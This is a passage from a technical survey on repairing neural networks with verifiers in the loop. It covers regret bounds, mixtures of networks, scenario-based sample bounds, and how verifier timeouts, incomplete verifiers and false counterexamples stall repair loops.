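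The first variant is the game from the start of this section. They report that it has a much better bound than Mutapcic and Boyd's method, whose bound is exponential in the dimension, and that it was far faster in practice. The second variant needs no full solver and takes no more rounds than the method of Ben-Tal and colleagues. In their tests on portfolio problems, full solvers were faster on small problems and gradient steps were faster on large ones.

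The regret bound doesn't involve J. An operator who wants a repair with low J can add the constraint J(θ) ≤ c and search for the smallest c that works. *First-order algorithms for robust optimization problems via convex-concave saddle-point Lagrangian reformulation* (Postek and Shtern, 2021) avoids this search by handling the objective and the constraints in a single run. The method takes on the order of 1/ε² steps in general, but only 1/ε if the constraints are linear in both the decision and the uncertain quantity. For ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, that is 100 steps instead of 10,000.

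### Why random choices don't help against a verifier

Ben-Tal and colleagues' second method does not require a convex input set. It adds random noise to the record of past rounds and picks the input that is worst for the noisy total. *Adversaries in Online Learning Revisited* (Pokutta and Xu, 2021) shows that this method can accept an impossible specification.

In the paper's example, the weights θ must satisfy x·θ ≥ 1 for every x in the triangle with corners (1, 1), (−1, −1) and (2, 1). The allowed weights form another triangle, with corners (0, 1), (−2, −1) and (0, 0). No θ passes at both (1, 1) and (−1, −1), because the two products have opposite signs. But the method always picks a corner as its input, and each corner has some allowed weights that pass there, so the solver never reports a failure. The method returns an average on the segment between (0, 1) and (−2, −1), where the worst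 product is at most −0.2, whereas θ = (0, 0) has a worst product of 0.

The error is in applying the noisy method's regret guarantee, which assumes an opponent that may know all past random draws but not the current one. Here the solver receives the chosen input, and so the effect of the current draw, before it answers. Repair has the same problem with the roles swapped, since a verifier always has access to the weights it is checking. Adding noise to the weights therefore gives no protection. Gradient descent keeps its guarantee because it doesn't rely on a hidden draw.

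### The ordinary loop as "follow the leader"

A learner follows the leader if it always plays the weights with the lowest total loss so far. The ordinary repair loop does this for the loss max(0, −g), because the weights with zero total loss are exactly those that satisfy g ≥ 0 for every counterexample on the list. J determines which of these weights the loop picks.

Follow the leader has no general regret guarantee, even for convex losses. The example g(θ,x) = θx shows this again, with θ and x both between −1 and 1 and the loss −θx. Starting from θ = 1, the worst input is −1, and θ = −1 then minimises the total loss. The worst input for θ = −1 is 1, which makes the total loss zero for every θ. If the learner breaks this tie in favour of θ = 1, the cycle repeats. The learner then has a loss of 1 in every round, while keeping θ = 0 would have given a loss of zero.

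With the loss max(0, −g), the same game ends after two counterexamples, since only θ = 0 passes at both inputs. More generally, if a correct repair exists and the weights are bounded, the packing argument limits how many rounds can have a violation above any given size. The average violation in the ordinary loop therefore tends to zero, even for networks. This guarantee is nearly useless because the rate is so slow. With p weights, halving the bound takes about 2ᵖ times as many rounds, compared with four times as many for gradient descent on a convex problem.

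*Online Non-Convex Learning* (Suggala and Netrapalli, 2019) states that no deterministic learner can have a general regret guarantee when losses are nonconvex. For example, suppose θ lies between 0 and 1, and in each round the opponent chooses a spike-shaped loss that is 1 at the learner's current θ and falls to zero at a distance of 0.1. The learner loses 1 every round. Each loss averages at most 0.1 over the whole interval, so some fixed θ has an average loss of at most 0.1 per round, and the regret after T rounds is at least 0.9T. If some θ passes everywhere, this opponent can't keep going against the ordinary loop, because it would run out of places for new spikes.

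### Mixtures of networks

The nonconvex results get around this by hiding the learner's current choice from the opponent. What they produce is a random mixture of networks.

Agarwal, Gonen and Hazan (2018), in *Learning in Non-convex Games with an Optimization Oracle*, assume a solver that finds the global minimum of the sum of past losses minus a random linear term σ·θ. The random term limits how far the solver's choice moves between rounds, on average. An ordinary penalty on the size of the weights doesn't do this for ReLUs, because an inactive unit outputs zero whether its input is just below zero or far below it. In a two-player game, both players use such a solver, and neither sees the other's current choice. For repair, this means that a solver chooses inputs using only the past networks, and the final network is drawn at random from all T rounds.

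Agarwal and colleagues' bound is on the order of 1/ε³ rounds, times a polynomial in p. Suggala and Netrapalli improve this to about p³/ε² and allow small errors in the solver. For all 13,305 weights of an ACAS Xu network and ε = 0.01, p³/ε² is about 2 × 10¹⁶, ignoring constants. *Follow the Perturbed Leader* (Suggala and Netrapalli, 2020) arranges T solver calls into about √T rounds of √T parallel calls, so a million calls would take about a thousand rounds. The nonconvex version of that result assumes smooth functions, which excludes ReLU networks.

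All three papers assume that a global solver is available. Suggala and Netrapalli defend this by noting that gradient descent seems to find nearly optimal weights for deep networks reasonably fast. For a repair loop, assuming a global solver again means assuming, without proof, that the removal step always succeeds.

Chen, Lucier and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Optimization for Non-Convex Objectives*, study a finite set of m losses. An opponent assigns a probability to each loss and raises it whenever the loss is high. A solver then returns weights whose expected loss is at most α times the lowest possible. After T rounds, with losses between 0 and 1, a network drawn at random from all rounds has an expected loss of at most

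ατ + √(2·ln m / T)

for each of the m losses, where τ is the best worst-case loss of any single network. For a grid of 10¹⁰ inputs and an error term of 0.01, T is about 460,000. If a correct repair exists, τ is zero and the factor α disappears, but the solver then has to reach zero loss whenever that is possible, so it is no longer approximate in any useful sense.

A mixture can look perfect at every input without containing a single correct network. Take the network from the cycling example, net(x) = θ₁·(1 − x) + θ₂·x − 1, and choose between the weights (2, 0) and (0, 2) by a coin toss. The outputs are 1 − 2x and 2x − 1, which average to exactly zero at every input. Yet each network violates the property on half of the interval, by up to 1. (The average weights, (1, 1), are correct, but only because this example is linear in θ.)

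The loss max(0, −g) prevents good outputs from cancelling bad ones, but the expected violation can still be low when every network in the mixture fails somewhere. Suppose 100 networks each fail by 1 on a different hundredth of X. If one is drawn at random, the expected violation is only 0.01 at every input, yet a verifier would reject all 100. Such a mixture may be acceptable where errors are independent and do little harm, but an aircraft controller drawn from it would always have inputs on which it fails.

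Chen and colleagues prove that finding one solution that matches the mixture is NP-hard in general, even with an exact solver for every weighted combination of the losses. Averaging the networks' weights can also fail, as in the earlier example with two swapped hidden units. *Efficient Regret Minimization in Non-Convex Games* (2017) weakens the goal by defining a local equilibrium that efficient algorithms can reach in any nonconvex game. However, a network at a local equilibrium may still violate the property.

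### Averaging outputs instead of weights

Chen and colleagues turn the mixture into one predictor by running all T networks and averaging their outputs. This keeps the guarantee if the loss is convex in the outputs, as it is for a linear property, even if it is not convex in the weights.

φ2 doesn't. Suppose there were only three scores, and two networks gave (0.6, 1, 0) and (0.6, 0, 1) at the same input. Neither ranks the first action highest, so both pass. Their average is (0.6, 0.5, 0.5), which does rank it highest and fails.

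In experiments on handwritten digits, Chen and colleagues trained 50 networks against sets of four kinds of image corruption. The expected loss of a randomly drawn network on the worst corruption was between 1.25 and 1.31, depending on the set. Averaging the 50 outputs reduced it to between 0.19 and 0.34. These figures are averages over test images, so the loss on the worst input could be much higher. To prove a property of the combined predictor, a verifier would have to treat it as one large network, which would have 15,000 ReLUs if it combined 50 ACAS Xu networks.

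### How many counterexamples a vote needs

Voting gives a much smaller bound on the number of calls to a perfect attack oracle, which returns a counterexample whenever one exists. Suppose the property requires one particular class at each input, and at least one of N candidate networks satisfies it. The candidates that are correct on all stored counterexamples vote, and the class with the most votes is the output. If the vote is wrong at an input x, at most half of these candidates chose the right class. Storing x removes the rest, so each counterexample at least halves the number of candidates. The vote is correct after at most log₂ N counterexamples, and one more call confirms it.

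For a network with 13,305 weights of 32 bits each, the bound is 425,760 counterexamples, compared with up to 2⁴²⁵⁷⁶⁰ for a loop that proposes one network at a time.

With continuous weights, N is infinite. The smallest mistake bound that a deterministic learner can guarantee is the Littlestone dimension, which can be infinite even for one weight. Suppose the correct class depends on whether x lies above an unknown threshold between 0 and 1, and the learner finds out the class only at counterexamples. An opponent can always pick the midpoint of the remaining possible thresholds and declare the learner's answer there wrong.

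A margin makes the number finite again. With R, L and m as in the packing bound, and some weights in the ball that have margin m everywhere, it is enough to consider (1 + 2RL/m)ᵖ candidates, spread so that every point of the ball is within m/L of one. At least one of them satisfies the property. By this calculation the vote needs at most

p · log₂(1 + 2RL/m)

counterexamples. For p = 1,000 and RL/m = 10, that is 4,392, where the packing bound for single networks was about 10¹³²². Unlike the cutting-plane bounds, this one doesn't need convexity. But the object that the verifier has to check is a vote among up to 10¹³²² networks, which nobody can compute.

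## Stopping on random tests instead of a proof

When verification takes too much computation, a repair loop can use random tests to get a weaker guarantee than a proof. It draws inputs at random from a stated distribution, such as the uniform distribution on the box X, and tests the network on them. The tests are meant to show that the network's violation rate, the fraction of inputs drawn this way on which the property fails, is at most ε. Because the draws may be unlucky, the guarantee has a confidence level 1 − β, meaning that the chance of the loop accepting a network with a violation rate above ε is at most β.

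### Testing a fixed network

If the violation rate is above ε, a random input passes with probability below 1 − ε, and N independent inputs all pass with probability below (1 − ε)ᴺ. This is at most β if

N ≥ ln(1/β) / ln(1/(1 − ε)).

*Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems* (Alamo, Tempo and colleagues, 2013) gives the same count. For ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁶, the network has to pass on 1,375 samples, whatever its size and the shape of g. Raising the confidence to β = 10⁻¹² only doubles the number to 2,750. Reducing ε increases it far more, to about 14 billion samples for ε = 10⁻⁹ and β = 10⁻⁶. On a network as small as those of ACAS Xu, that is roughly 2 × 10¹⁴ multiplications, which a modern graphics processor can do in minutes.

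A network with a low violation rate can still fail throughout a whole region of inputs. If X is the unit cube in five dimensions and the property fails on a box of side 0.1, that box fills only 10⁻⁵ of X, and 1,375 random samples have about a 1.4% chance of hitting it. In higher dimensions, even large boxes become hard to hit. For images of 28 × 28 pixels, a box that covers 99% of every pixel's range fills only 0.04% of X. Even gradient attacks generally missed the φ2 violations of ACAS Xu networks, so a random test might accept some of those networks without repair.

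The guarantee also depends on the distribution the tests are drawn from, which properties such as φ2 don't specify. If real encounters follow a different distribution, with a density at most c times the test density everywhere, the real violation rate can be as high as cε. Distributionally robust optimization, which Kuhn and colleagues survey, instead looks for the decision that does best under the worst distribution in a chosen family.

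### Testing in every round

A repair loop tests many networks, and each test may wrongly accept a network. With β = 0.05, a single test needs 299 samples. But if the loop produces 100 networks in a row with violation rates just above 0.01, the chance that at least one passes is about 99%.

The loop therefore has to split β over the rounds. One way is to allow round k an error probability of

β_k = 6β/(π²k²).

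The values β_k add up to β over infinitely many rounds. With ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁶, the test takes 1,425 samples in round 1, 1,883 in round 10 and 2,799 in round 1,000. The sample count grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of β_k. Alamo and colleagues prove that this works for any split that adds up to at most β, however the loop chooses its networks. If the operator limits the loop to 100 rounds in advance, splitting β equally requires 1,833 samples per round.

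Each test needs new samples. After a failed test, the loop normally adds the failing inputs to its list of counterexamples, and the next network handles them correctly by design. Repeating the test on the same inputs would therefore give little evidence that the network is correct on others. Old test samples can still be useful for training.

### When the loop stops

In the creeping-weight example, where the weight θ has to reach 1, random tests can end a loop that would otherwise run forever. Suppose the loop starts at θ = 0 and stores every failing sample. After the first 1,425 draws, the removal step raises θ to the largest of them, about 0.9993 on average. The second test uses 1,563 new draws, and the network passes unless one of them is larger than all the earlier ones. Its chance of passing is 48%, rising to 65% in the third round. The loop soon stops, but the accepted weight is always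 below 1, so the network still violates the property somewhere.

Every failed test is a genuine counterexample, so the earlier termination bounds still apply. For example, with a margin and bounded weights, the packing bound limits the number of failed tests, provided that every removal step either fixes all the counterexamples on the list or proves that this is impossible.

A test that allows no violations can reject every network forever if no network satisfies the property on every input. In an example from Alamo and colleagues, a weight θ between 0 and 1 must satisfy x − θ ≥ 0 for all x from −0.08 to 1. At θ = 0 the property fails on 7.4% of inputs, which is acceptable for ε = 0.1. But with β = 10⁻⁴ and the split above, the chance that any network passes in the first million rounds is below 1%. Later tests use more samples, so they are harder to pass.

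To avoid this, the test can allow m_k violations in round k if it uses

(1/ε) · (m_k + ln(1/β_k) + √(2·m_k·ln(1/β_k)))

samples. With ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁶, allowing ten violations in round 10 takes about 4,840 samples. Alamo and colleagues prove that the loop then stops with probability one under two conditions. The number of allowed violations must grow faster than ln(1/β_k), which m_k = k does. From some round on, the loop must also have at least a fixed chance of proposing a network whose violation rate is below some fixed number smaller than ε.

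### Training on the samples

Scenario optimization draws N random inputs, called scenarios, and finds the weights that minimise J while satisfying the property at all of them. It doesn't use the test. It needs far more than 1,375 inputs, because a network with 1,000 free weights may satisfy the property at all the sampled inputs and violate it elsewhere.

Campi and Garatti proved the main theorem in 2008, and Mohajerin Esfahani, Sutter and Lygeros (2013), in *Performance Bounds for the Scenario Approach*, restate it. It assumes that for every input the allowed weights form a convex set, that the cost is linear, and that the problem with N samples has a unique solution. If there are n unknowns, the solution's violation rate exceeds ε with probability at most

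Σ C(N,i) · εⁱ · (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed over i = 0, …, n − 1,

where C(N,i) is the number of ways to choose i samples out of N. This sum is the probability that a coin which lands heads with probability ε does so fewer than n times in N tosses.

The number of unknowns matters because at most n samples can be support constraints, meaning that removing any one of them would lower the minimum objective value. If we draw one more input, the solution for the first N samples can fail there only if the new input is a support constraint among all N + 1. Since all N + 1 inputs come from the same distribution, the chance of this is at most n/(N + 1), which also bounds the average violation rate.

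Calafiore (2016), in *On Repetitive Scenario Design*, notes that the theorem holds for any distribution and that some problems attain the bound exactly. He gives (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + n − 1) as a sufficient number of samples. A cost such as the squared distance isn't linear, but one extra unknown t with t ≥ J(θ) makes it so. This gives n = p + 1, and the number becomes

(2/ε)(ln(1/β) + p).

For p = 1,000, ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁶, this is about 202,800. A tighter formula from Alamo and colleagues gives about 118,000, still 86 times the number needed to test a fixed network.

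The convexity condition again limits the theorem to cases such as last-layer repairs of linear properties. For the 255 last-layer weights and biases of an ACAS Xu network, the tighter formula gives 35,300 samples. φ2 does not qualify directly, but Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues extend the theorem to problems that offer a choice between M convex problems by replacing β with β/M. If a repair uses the earlier workaround for φ2 and chooses one turn for each of 100 parts of X, then M = 4¹⁰⁰, but the number of samples rises only to about 68,600. Finding the best of the 4¹⁰⁰ choices still requires a mixed-integer solver.

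### Trading samples for rounds

Solving one problem with that many constraints may take too long. Calafiore solves a smaller problem, tests the result on fresh samples, and starts again with a new set of constraints if the test fails. The rounds are independent, so if each small problem has at least a 60% chance of giving a good design and the test is perfect, the expected number of rounds is at most 1.67, and the chance of needing more than 23 is below 10⁻⁹.

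In one of Calafiore's control problems, with 11 unknowns, ε = 0.005 and β = 10⁻¹², solving the problem in one step needed 10,440 samples and took 2,790 seconds. His method used 2,000 samples per solve and 63,000 per test. Over 100 runs, it took an average of 1.27 rounds and 224 seconds, and never more than four rounds. Test samples are faster to process because each one is only put through a formula, while each sample used in a solve adds a constraint to the optimization problem.

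Chamanbaz, Dabbene and colleagues (2013), in *Sequential Randomized Algorithms for Convex Optimization in the Presence of Uncertainty*, fix the maximum number of rounds in advance. The design problem grows each round, and the last one contains enough samples for the scenario theorem to apply without a test. The procedure therefore always stops, although in the worst case it takes more computation than solving a single large problem. Both methods require convexity.

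### Counterexamples are not random draws

The scenario theorem requires independent draws from the stated distribution. A verifier or an attack instead picks inputs because the current network fails on them, so the theorem does not apply to the counterexamples on a repair loop's list. Readers could easily think it does, because Boetius and colleagues call the removal step a scenario optimisation problem, but they do not claim that the theorem's probabilistic guarantee holds there.

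In the creeping-weight example, which has one unknown, the theorem requires 1,375 samples for ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁶. But after 1,375 counterexamples from the early-exit verifier, the weight is still below 1/2, and the property fails on more than half of all inputs.

Searching is safe if the loop first draws a pool of N random inputs and looks for counterexamples only within it. The pool is finite, so the loop stops if every removal step fixes all the counterexamples on the list. If the removal steps are also exact, the final weights minimise J for the whole pool, by the same argument as for optimality on termination. The scenario theorem therefore applies to all N inputs, even though the optimizer only handles the few on the list.

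### Samples that determine a nonconvex repair

When a repair changes all the weights, the number of support constraints may exceed the number of unknowns. Campi, Garatti and Ramponi (2018) therefore assess the guarantee only after solving the problem. They look for a support sub-sample, a subset of the samples that would have produced the same solution by itself. The fewer samples it contains, the stronger the guarantee. Garatti's *Non-convex scenario optimization* shows that the main results of this "wait-and-judge" approach, first proved for convex problems, also hold for non-convex ones.

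A repair loop that searches a random pool produces such a sub-sample automatically. Suppose it stops after storing k of the N inputs. The following calculation then bounds the violation rate:

1. The final network depends on the pool only through the k stored inputs, so the other N − k inputs act as a fresh test of it.
2. Nobody knew in advance which k inputs the loop would store. There are at most Nᵏ ways to pick them in order, and N possible values of k.
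3. Splitting β equally over all these cases, as over the rounds of a loop, bounds the violation rate with confidence 1 − β by about

 ((k + 1)·ln N + ln(1/β)) / (N − k).

With a pool of 100,000 inputs, 50 stored counterexamples and β = 10⁻⁶, the bound is 0.6%. It doesn't require convexity or a minimiser, and it doesn't depend on the number of weights. It applies to gradient training if the result depends only on the stored list and on things fixed before the inputs are drawn, such as the original weights, the training data and the random seed. But if training uses the whole pool in every step, each input may influence the weights, so k may equal N, and the bound is useless.

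For other training methods, finding a small sub-sample can be difficult. *Two-stage Robust Energy Storage Planning with Probabilistic Guarantees* (2021) describes a greedy method that removes samples until no more can be removed, which requires solving one nonconvex problem per sample. *Robustness certificates in data-driven non-convex optimization with additively-uncertain constraints* (2026) notes that finding the smallest sub-sample may be a very hard combinatorial problem, and that even the smallest may be as large as N. *Computing Essential Sets for Convex and Non-convex Scenario Problems* (2019) mentions a case in which every sample is needed.

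The two-bias network comes close to this with the cost function that favours a dip to −1. With 1,000 random inputs on the list, the widest gap between inputs averages about 0.0075, and the dip goes there. A shorter list gives the same solution only if none of its gaps is wider, so it needs at least 130 inputs, even though only two weights are free.

Another option is to count the possible networks. Alamo and colleagues show that if the weights come from a finite set of M candidates, ln(M/β)/ε samples are enough to guarantee, with confidence 1 − β, that every candidate that passes on every sample has a violation rate of at most ε. This holds however training found the weights. For ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁶, an ACAS Xu network with 13,305 weights needs 29.5 million samples at 32 bits per weight, or 7.4 million at 8 bits. Training sets of this size are large, but not impossible for such a small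 network.

### Neural certificates from samples

Recent work applies these ideas to neural networks that serve as certificates for a control system. *Data-Driven Certificate Synthesis* (2025) trains such a network by subgradient descent on sampled trajectories and bounds the probability that the certificate fails for a new trajectory. The bound depends on the size of a compression set, a small subset of the samples that would have produced the same network on its own. *Continuous-time Data-driven Barrier Certificate Synthesis* (2025) builds this set during training by adding samples whose loss is at least as high as the highest loss already in the set. This closely resembles a repair loop that searches a pool for the worst counterexample.

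*Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) uses the convex theorem. It first trains a controller and a certificate by any convenient method, then solves for only some of the certificate's parameters with a linear program on random states. The same two stages would suit a last-layer repair, as long as the linear program uses new samples. If the frozen layers had already been trained on those samples, the constraints would no longer be independent draws. The method scales better than the paper's bound-based training, but allows a small chance of violation.

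A violation rate can also be bounded with certainty instead of with confidence 1 − β. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) computes a guaranteed range for the probability that a network is safe. The method uses samples to locate the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs, then uses regression trees to divide the input space into safe, unsafe and undecided parts, and keeps refining this division. Li, Chen and colleagues tested it on ACAS Xu, among other benchmarks. However, the result still concerns a probability under a stated distribution.

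### From most inputs to all inputs

None of these guarantees rules out a counterexample. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) notes that, for learned certificates, a bound on the violation rate need not account for the worst case. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues give an example in which the scenario solution is wrong with probability one; it is the creeping weight example in different notation.

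They also show how to turn a bound on the violation rate into a bound on the worst violation over all inputs, under two more conditions. The value of g must change by at most L_x per unit of distance between inputs, and every ball of radius r around a point of X must have probability at least q(r), where q increases with r. If the worst violation is v, the property also fails at every input less than v/L_x away from the worst one, so the violation rate is at least q(v/L_x). Therefore, if the rate is at most ε, the worst violation is at most L_x · r, where r is the radius with q(r) = ε.

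Adding a margin to the test turns this into a guarantee that the property holds. If the test requires g ≥ m instead of g ≥ 0, with m = L_x · r, then g can fall at most m below that value, so it is non-negative on all of X, again with confidence 1 − β. For convex problems, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues also show that the scenario cost can lie below J* by at most L_x · r times a constant. They compute this constant from any known weights that satisfy the property with a margin everywhere.

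The number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs. On the unit cube in d dimensions, with distance measured by the largest difference in any coordinate, a ball of radius r around a corner covers only rᵈ of the cube. For d = 5 and r = 0.1, ε must be 10⁻⁵, and a test of a fixed network with β = 10⁻⁶ needs 1.38 million samples. For r = 0.01, it needs 1.38 × 10¹¹. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues say this growth seems inherent in the approach.

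A regular grid works better than random samples here. Dividing each of the five ranges into five equal parts gives 3,125 cells, and every input is within 0.1 of the centre of its cell. If g ≥ 0.1 · L_x at all the centres, the property is certain to hold on all of X. Checking the centres takes about 440 times fewer evaluations than the random test. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* describes this kind of check for neural certificates, combining pointwise tests with an enforced limit on how fast the certificate can change. The number of cells also grows exponentially with the dimension, so an input of 784 pixels would need 5⁷⁸⁴ cells at the same spacing.

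## Timeouts, incomplete verifiers and false counterexamples

Apart from random testing, the methods so far assume a verifier that always finishes and is always right. Real verifiers sometimes run out of time, fail to prove a property that holds, report an input that is not a counterexample, or accept a network that violates the property. Accepting such a network ends the repair loop with a false proof, while the other faults usually make the loop stall.

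### Timeouts

If a search ends with a timeout or "unknown", the loop has no new input to add to its list. The removal step then solves the same problem as before. If it is deterministic, it returns the same weights, so the next search fails too. In the log, the list stops growing, the weights stay the same and every search runs to the time limit. Gradient training with a new random seed returns different weights, but there is no reason to expect them to be better than the old ones.

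Some timeouts are unavoidable, because branch and bound splits on another ReLU whenever its lower bound on g is negative, and in the worst case the number of cases grows exponentially with the number of ReLUs.

A small calculation shows how the cases multiply. Take a network with 30 inputs, each from −1 to 1, that computes ReLU(xᵢ) − ReLU(xᵢ) for every input, adds up the results and adds a bias c. The output is always c, so the property net(x) ≥ 0 holds whenever c ≥ 0. A common way to get a quick bound is to replace each ReLU r = max(0, z), with z between l < 0 and u > 0, by the linear constraints

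r ≥ 0, r ≥ z, r ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l).

This is a single-neuron relaxation, because it handles each unit separately. At xᵢ = 0 the constraints allow the first unit of a pair to be 0 and the second to be 1/2. Each pair can therefore lower the bound by 1/2, and the bound for the whole network is c − 15. Splitting on the sign of one input makes both of its units linear, which raises the bound by 1/2 in both cases. The verifier needs no splits when c = 15, but when c = 5 every branch needs 20, so it works through 2²⁰ cases, about a million.

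Verification time therefore depends on the weights, which the removal step changes in every round. In this example, lowering c by 1 quadruples the number of cases even though the network stays correct.

A preprocessing step could cancel these pairs, but harder versions exist. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) includes some in a set of test problems with known answers. In one family, two units share a weighted sum and differ only in their biases, so the output of one never falls below that of the other. None of the five verifiers in the study solved more than 36 of these 46 problems within ten minutes each.

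In *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report search trees of only 163 to 2,535 nodes on five image networks. They also found that the bound usually rises with each split along a branch, so their method fixes several ReLUs at once and then searches back for the point where the bound turns positive, instead of computing a bound after every split. This cut the average time by 17% to 30% but doesn't remove the exponential growth.

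### How often current verifiers fail to answer

The annual verification competition gives the best picture of how often verifiers leave problems unsolved. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, left 209 of the main track's 3,373 problems unsolved, or 6.2%. The runner-up, Vibecheck, left 7.9%, and PyRAT, in third place, left 20.6%. These figures include crashes, "unknown" answers and a few wrong results as well as timeouts.

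The averages hide large differences between benchmarks. Three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems. The rules limit each benchmark to six hours in total, which allowed an average of at most 116 seconds per ACAS Xu problem. Reluplex, by comparison, averaged about 39 minutes on the networks that violate φ2. The winner solved 80% of the problems on two larger image networks with 100 classes. It solved 63% of the 60 problems on a set of networks trained to be easier to certify, but the proposers had picked many hard cases. The same verifier had failed to solve 18 of the 60 within 1,000 seconds in an earlier run.

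Repaired networks may be harder to verify than the competition's. A removal step without a margin tends to leave g at exactly zero somewhere, and a network that only just satisfies its property is hard to verify. Troxell and colleagues tested this on networks that compute polynomials instead of using ReLUs. They placed the set of inputs at a chosen distance from a point where the network changes its answer. With a limit of 300 seconds, α,β-CROWN solved all five problems at a distance of 0.005, four at 0.001 and one at 0.0001. Five problems per setting is a small sample, but the trend is expected because a tiny gap needs a very tight bound. A margin in the removal step should therefore shorten the verifier runs as well as limit the number of rounds.

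### Getting a stalled loop moving

With a complete verifier, doubling the time limit after each timeout guarantees an answer eventually. If a search needs time T, longer than the first limit, the failed attempts together take less than 2T, so the total time is below 3T.

Another verifier may also solve the problem sooner. On 31 networks that Troxell and colleagues had tuned to be close to failure, NeuralSAT solved 27 problems and α,β-CROWN solved 19. On 14 networks built from pairs of units in which at least one unit is always on, α,β-CROWN solved 13 and NeuralSAT solved 6. Running several verifiers in parallel and taking the first answer avoids guessing which one suits the current weights.

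The loop can also change the weights without a counterexample. A correct network satisfies the property at every input in X, so the loop may store any of these inputs without excluding a correct repair. With exact removal steps, J_N also remains a lower bound on J*. After a timeout, it makes sense to attack the parts of X that the verifier left undecided and store the input with the smallest g. If g is positive there but below the margin m, the removal step has to change the weights to raise it. This excludes no repair that keeps the margin everywhere in X.

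If g is already at least m at every input the attack finds, the network may well be correct and the verifier's bound may well be too loose. In that case, storing more inputs won't help much.

### Correct networks that a verifier can't certify

An incomplete verifier computes a bound once, perhaps with a few splits, and returns "unknown" if the bound is negative. A repair loop that uses such a verifier can stop only at networks the verifier can certify, which may be a small fraction of the correct ones.

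The 30-input network is correct for every c ≥ 0, but the single-neuron relaxation without splits certifies it only for c ≥ 15. Interval bounds certify it only for c ≥ 30, because they allow the first unit of each pair to be 0 while the second is 1. Suppose a repair starts from c = −1, may change only c, and minimizes the squared change in c. The smallest squared change that makes the network correct is 1. The smallest that the relaxation accepts is 256, and the smallest that interval bounds accept is 961.

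For other networks the single-neuron relaxation loses nothing. Take the smallest repair of the two-bias network,

net(x) = 2·ReLU(x − 0.45) − ReLU(x) + 0.45 for x from 0 to 1,

whose true minimum is 0 and whose interval bound was −0.55. The second ReLU is always on, so it equals x exactly. The first has a positive weight, so only its lower constraints matter, and those are exact too. The relaxation therefore gives a bound of 0 and certifies the network.

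What a verifier can certify also depends on how the network computes its function. On the same interval, this network equals

ReLU(x − 0.45) + ReLU(0.45 − x),

and for this version even the interval bound is exactly 0. The two networks give the same outputs, but interval bounds can certify only one of them. A loop with a weak verifier thus has to find a network that is both correct and arranged in a suitable way, and the stored counterexamples say nothing about the arrangement.

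Splitting the inputs into small pieces makes even interval bounds tight enough for a proof if the network has a margin. If we cut the interval from 0 to 1 into pieces of width h, the interval bound for the first version is at least −h on every piece. If the repair raises the last bias by 0.01, pieces of width 0.01 are enough, and 100 bounds prove the property. Without the extra 0.01, no division works, however fine, because some piece always contains or begins at x = 0.45, and its bound is negative. The verifier would therefore keep splitting forever, even though the network is correct.

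### Training for easier verification

The removal step can steer towards networks that the verifier can handle, for instance by adding a small multiple of an interval-bound loss to its objective. Training then tightens the bounds as well as lowering the loss at the stored inputs. The competition's benchmarks include networks trained this way. For one of its two small vision transformers, the α,β-CROWN team gave the interval-bound loss a weight of 0.01. A small weight leaves most of the objective to accuracy, which matters because a large one can force damaging repairs like the one with c = 30.

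It also helps to reduce the number of unstable ReLUs, whose input can be positive or negative within X. A stable ReLU is linear on all of X, so the verifier never has to split on it. A removal step can penalize every ReLU whose input has a lower bound below zero and an upper bound above zero.

To find out which of these is worth trying, the log can record a few numbers that Troxell and colleagues use to explain timeouts. One is the fraction of unstable units. Another is the relative gap

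(smallest g found by sampling − interval bound) / |smallest g found by sampling|,

apart from a small constant in the denominator that prevents division by zero. For the two-bias network with the extra 0.01, the gap is (0.01 + 0.54)/0.01 = 55. In a benchmark of handwritten-digit classifiers, 16 problems had gaps of at least 200,000, far above the others, and Troxell and colleagues suggest loose bounds as the main obstacle there. They also measure over how many input directions g is sensitive. In their data, unstable units had little effect on timeouts when that number was small, so a high fraction of unstable units alone doesn't prove that they are the cause.

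### Spurious counterexamples

If the verifier returns a false counterexample, an input x where the network satisfies the property, the new constraint g(θ,x) ≥ 0 already holds. An exact removal step can then keep the current weights, since they were optimal for the earlier constraints and also satisfy the new one. The verifier gets the same network and may return the same x again. If it does, x appears repeatedly in the log, and running the network on x gives g ≥ 0.

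Checking each counterexample by running the network catches most of these cases. If the input fails the check, the loop should treat the verifier's answer as "unknown". The check is less reliable when g is so close to zero that rounding decides its sign.

Competition organizers have faced the same problem. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that met the constraints up to a fixed tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another earned points for a counterexample to it. Since 2026, Ladner and colleagues require the input to lie exactly within the allowed set, and they recompute the outputs with a fixed version of a standard program. If the outputs miss a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but the result doesn't count against a tool that answered "holds". This is fair to the tools, but a repair loop needs a stricter rule, because an input with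 g = 0.00005 could pass as a counterexample in the competition and would change nothing in a loop. A margin well above 0.0001 prevents this, because the removal step then has to raise g at that input above the size of such errors.

Troxell and colleagues also found false counterexamples in their tests. All 225 problems in their main set were supposed to satisfy their property, yet several verifiers reported violations. The researchers attribute many of these errors to numerical tolerances. For one family, they computed the exact size of the smallest input change that alters the network's answer and allowed changes of up to 0.999 times that size. Several verifiers wrongly reported a violation. Most of the known answers follow from a short proof, but those for the 22 polynomial networks are less certain because they were checked by a numerical search from 50 random starting points.

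### The ε–δ′ rule

Some properties involve functions such as sine or exponentials, for example when g describes how a controlled system moves. The general problem with sine is undecidable, so no solver can always give an exact answer. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, therefore define a weaker problem, in which a solver must either prove that a set of constraints has no solution or report that it has one after each constraint is relaxed by δ. If both are true, either answer is allowed. For bounded variables, this weaker problem is decidable, and with exponentials and trigonometric functions it is NP-complete.

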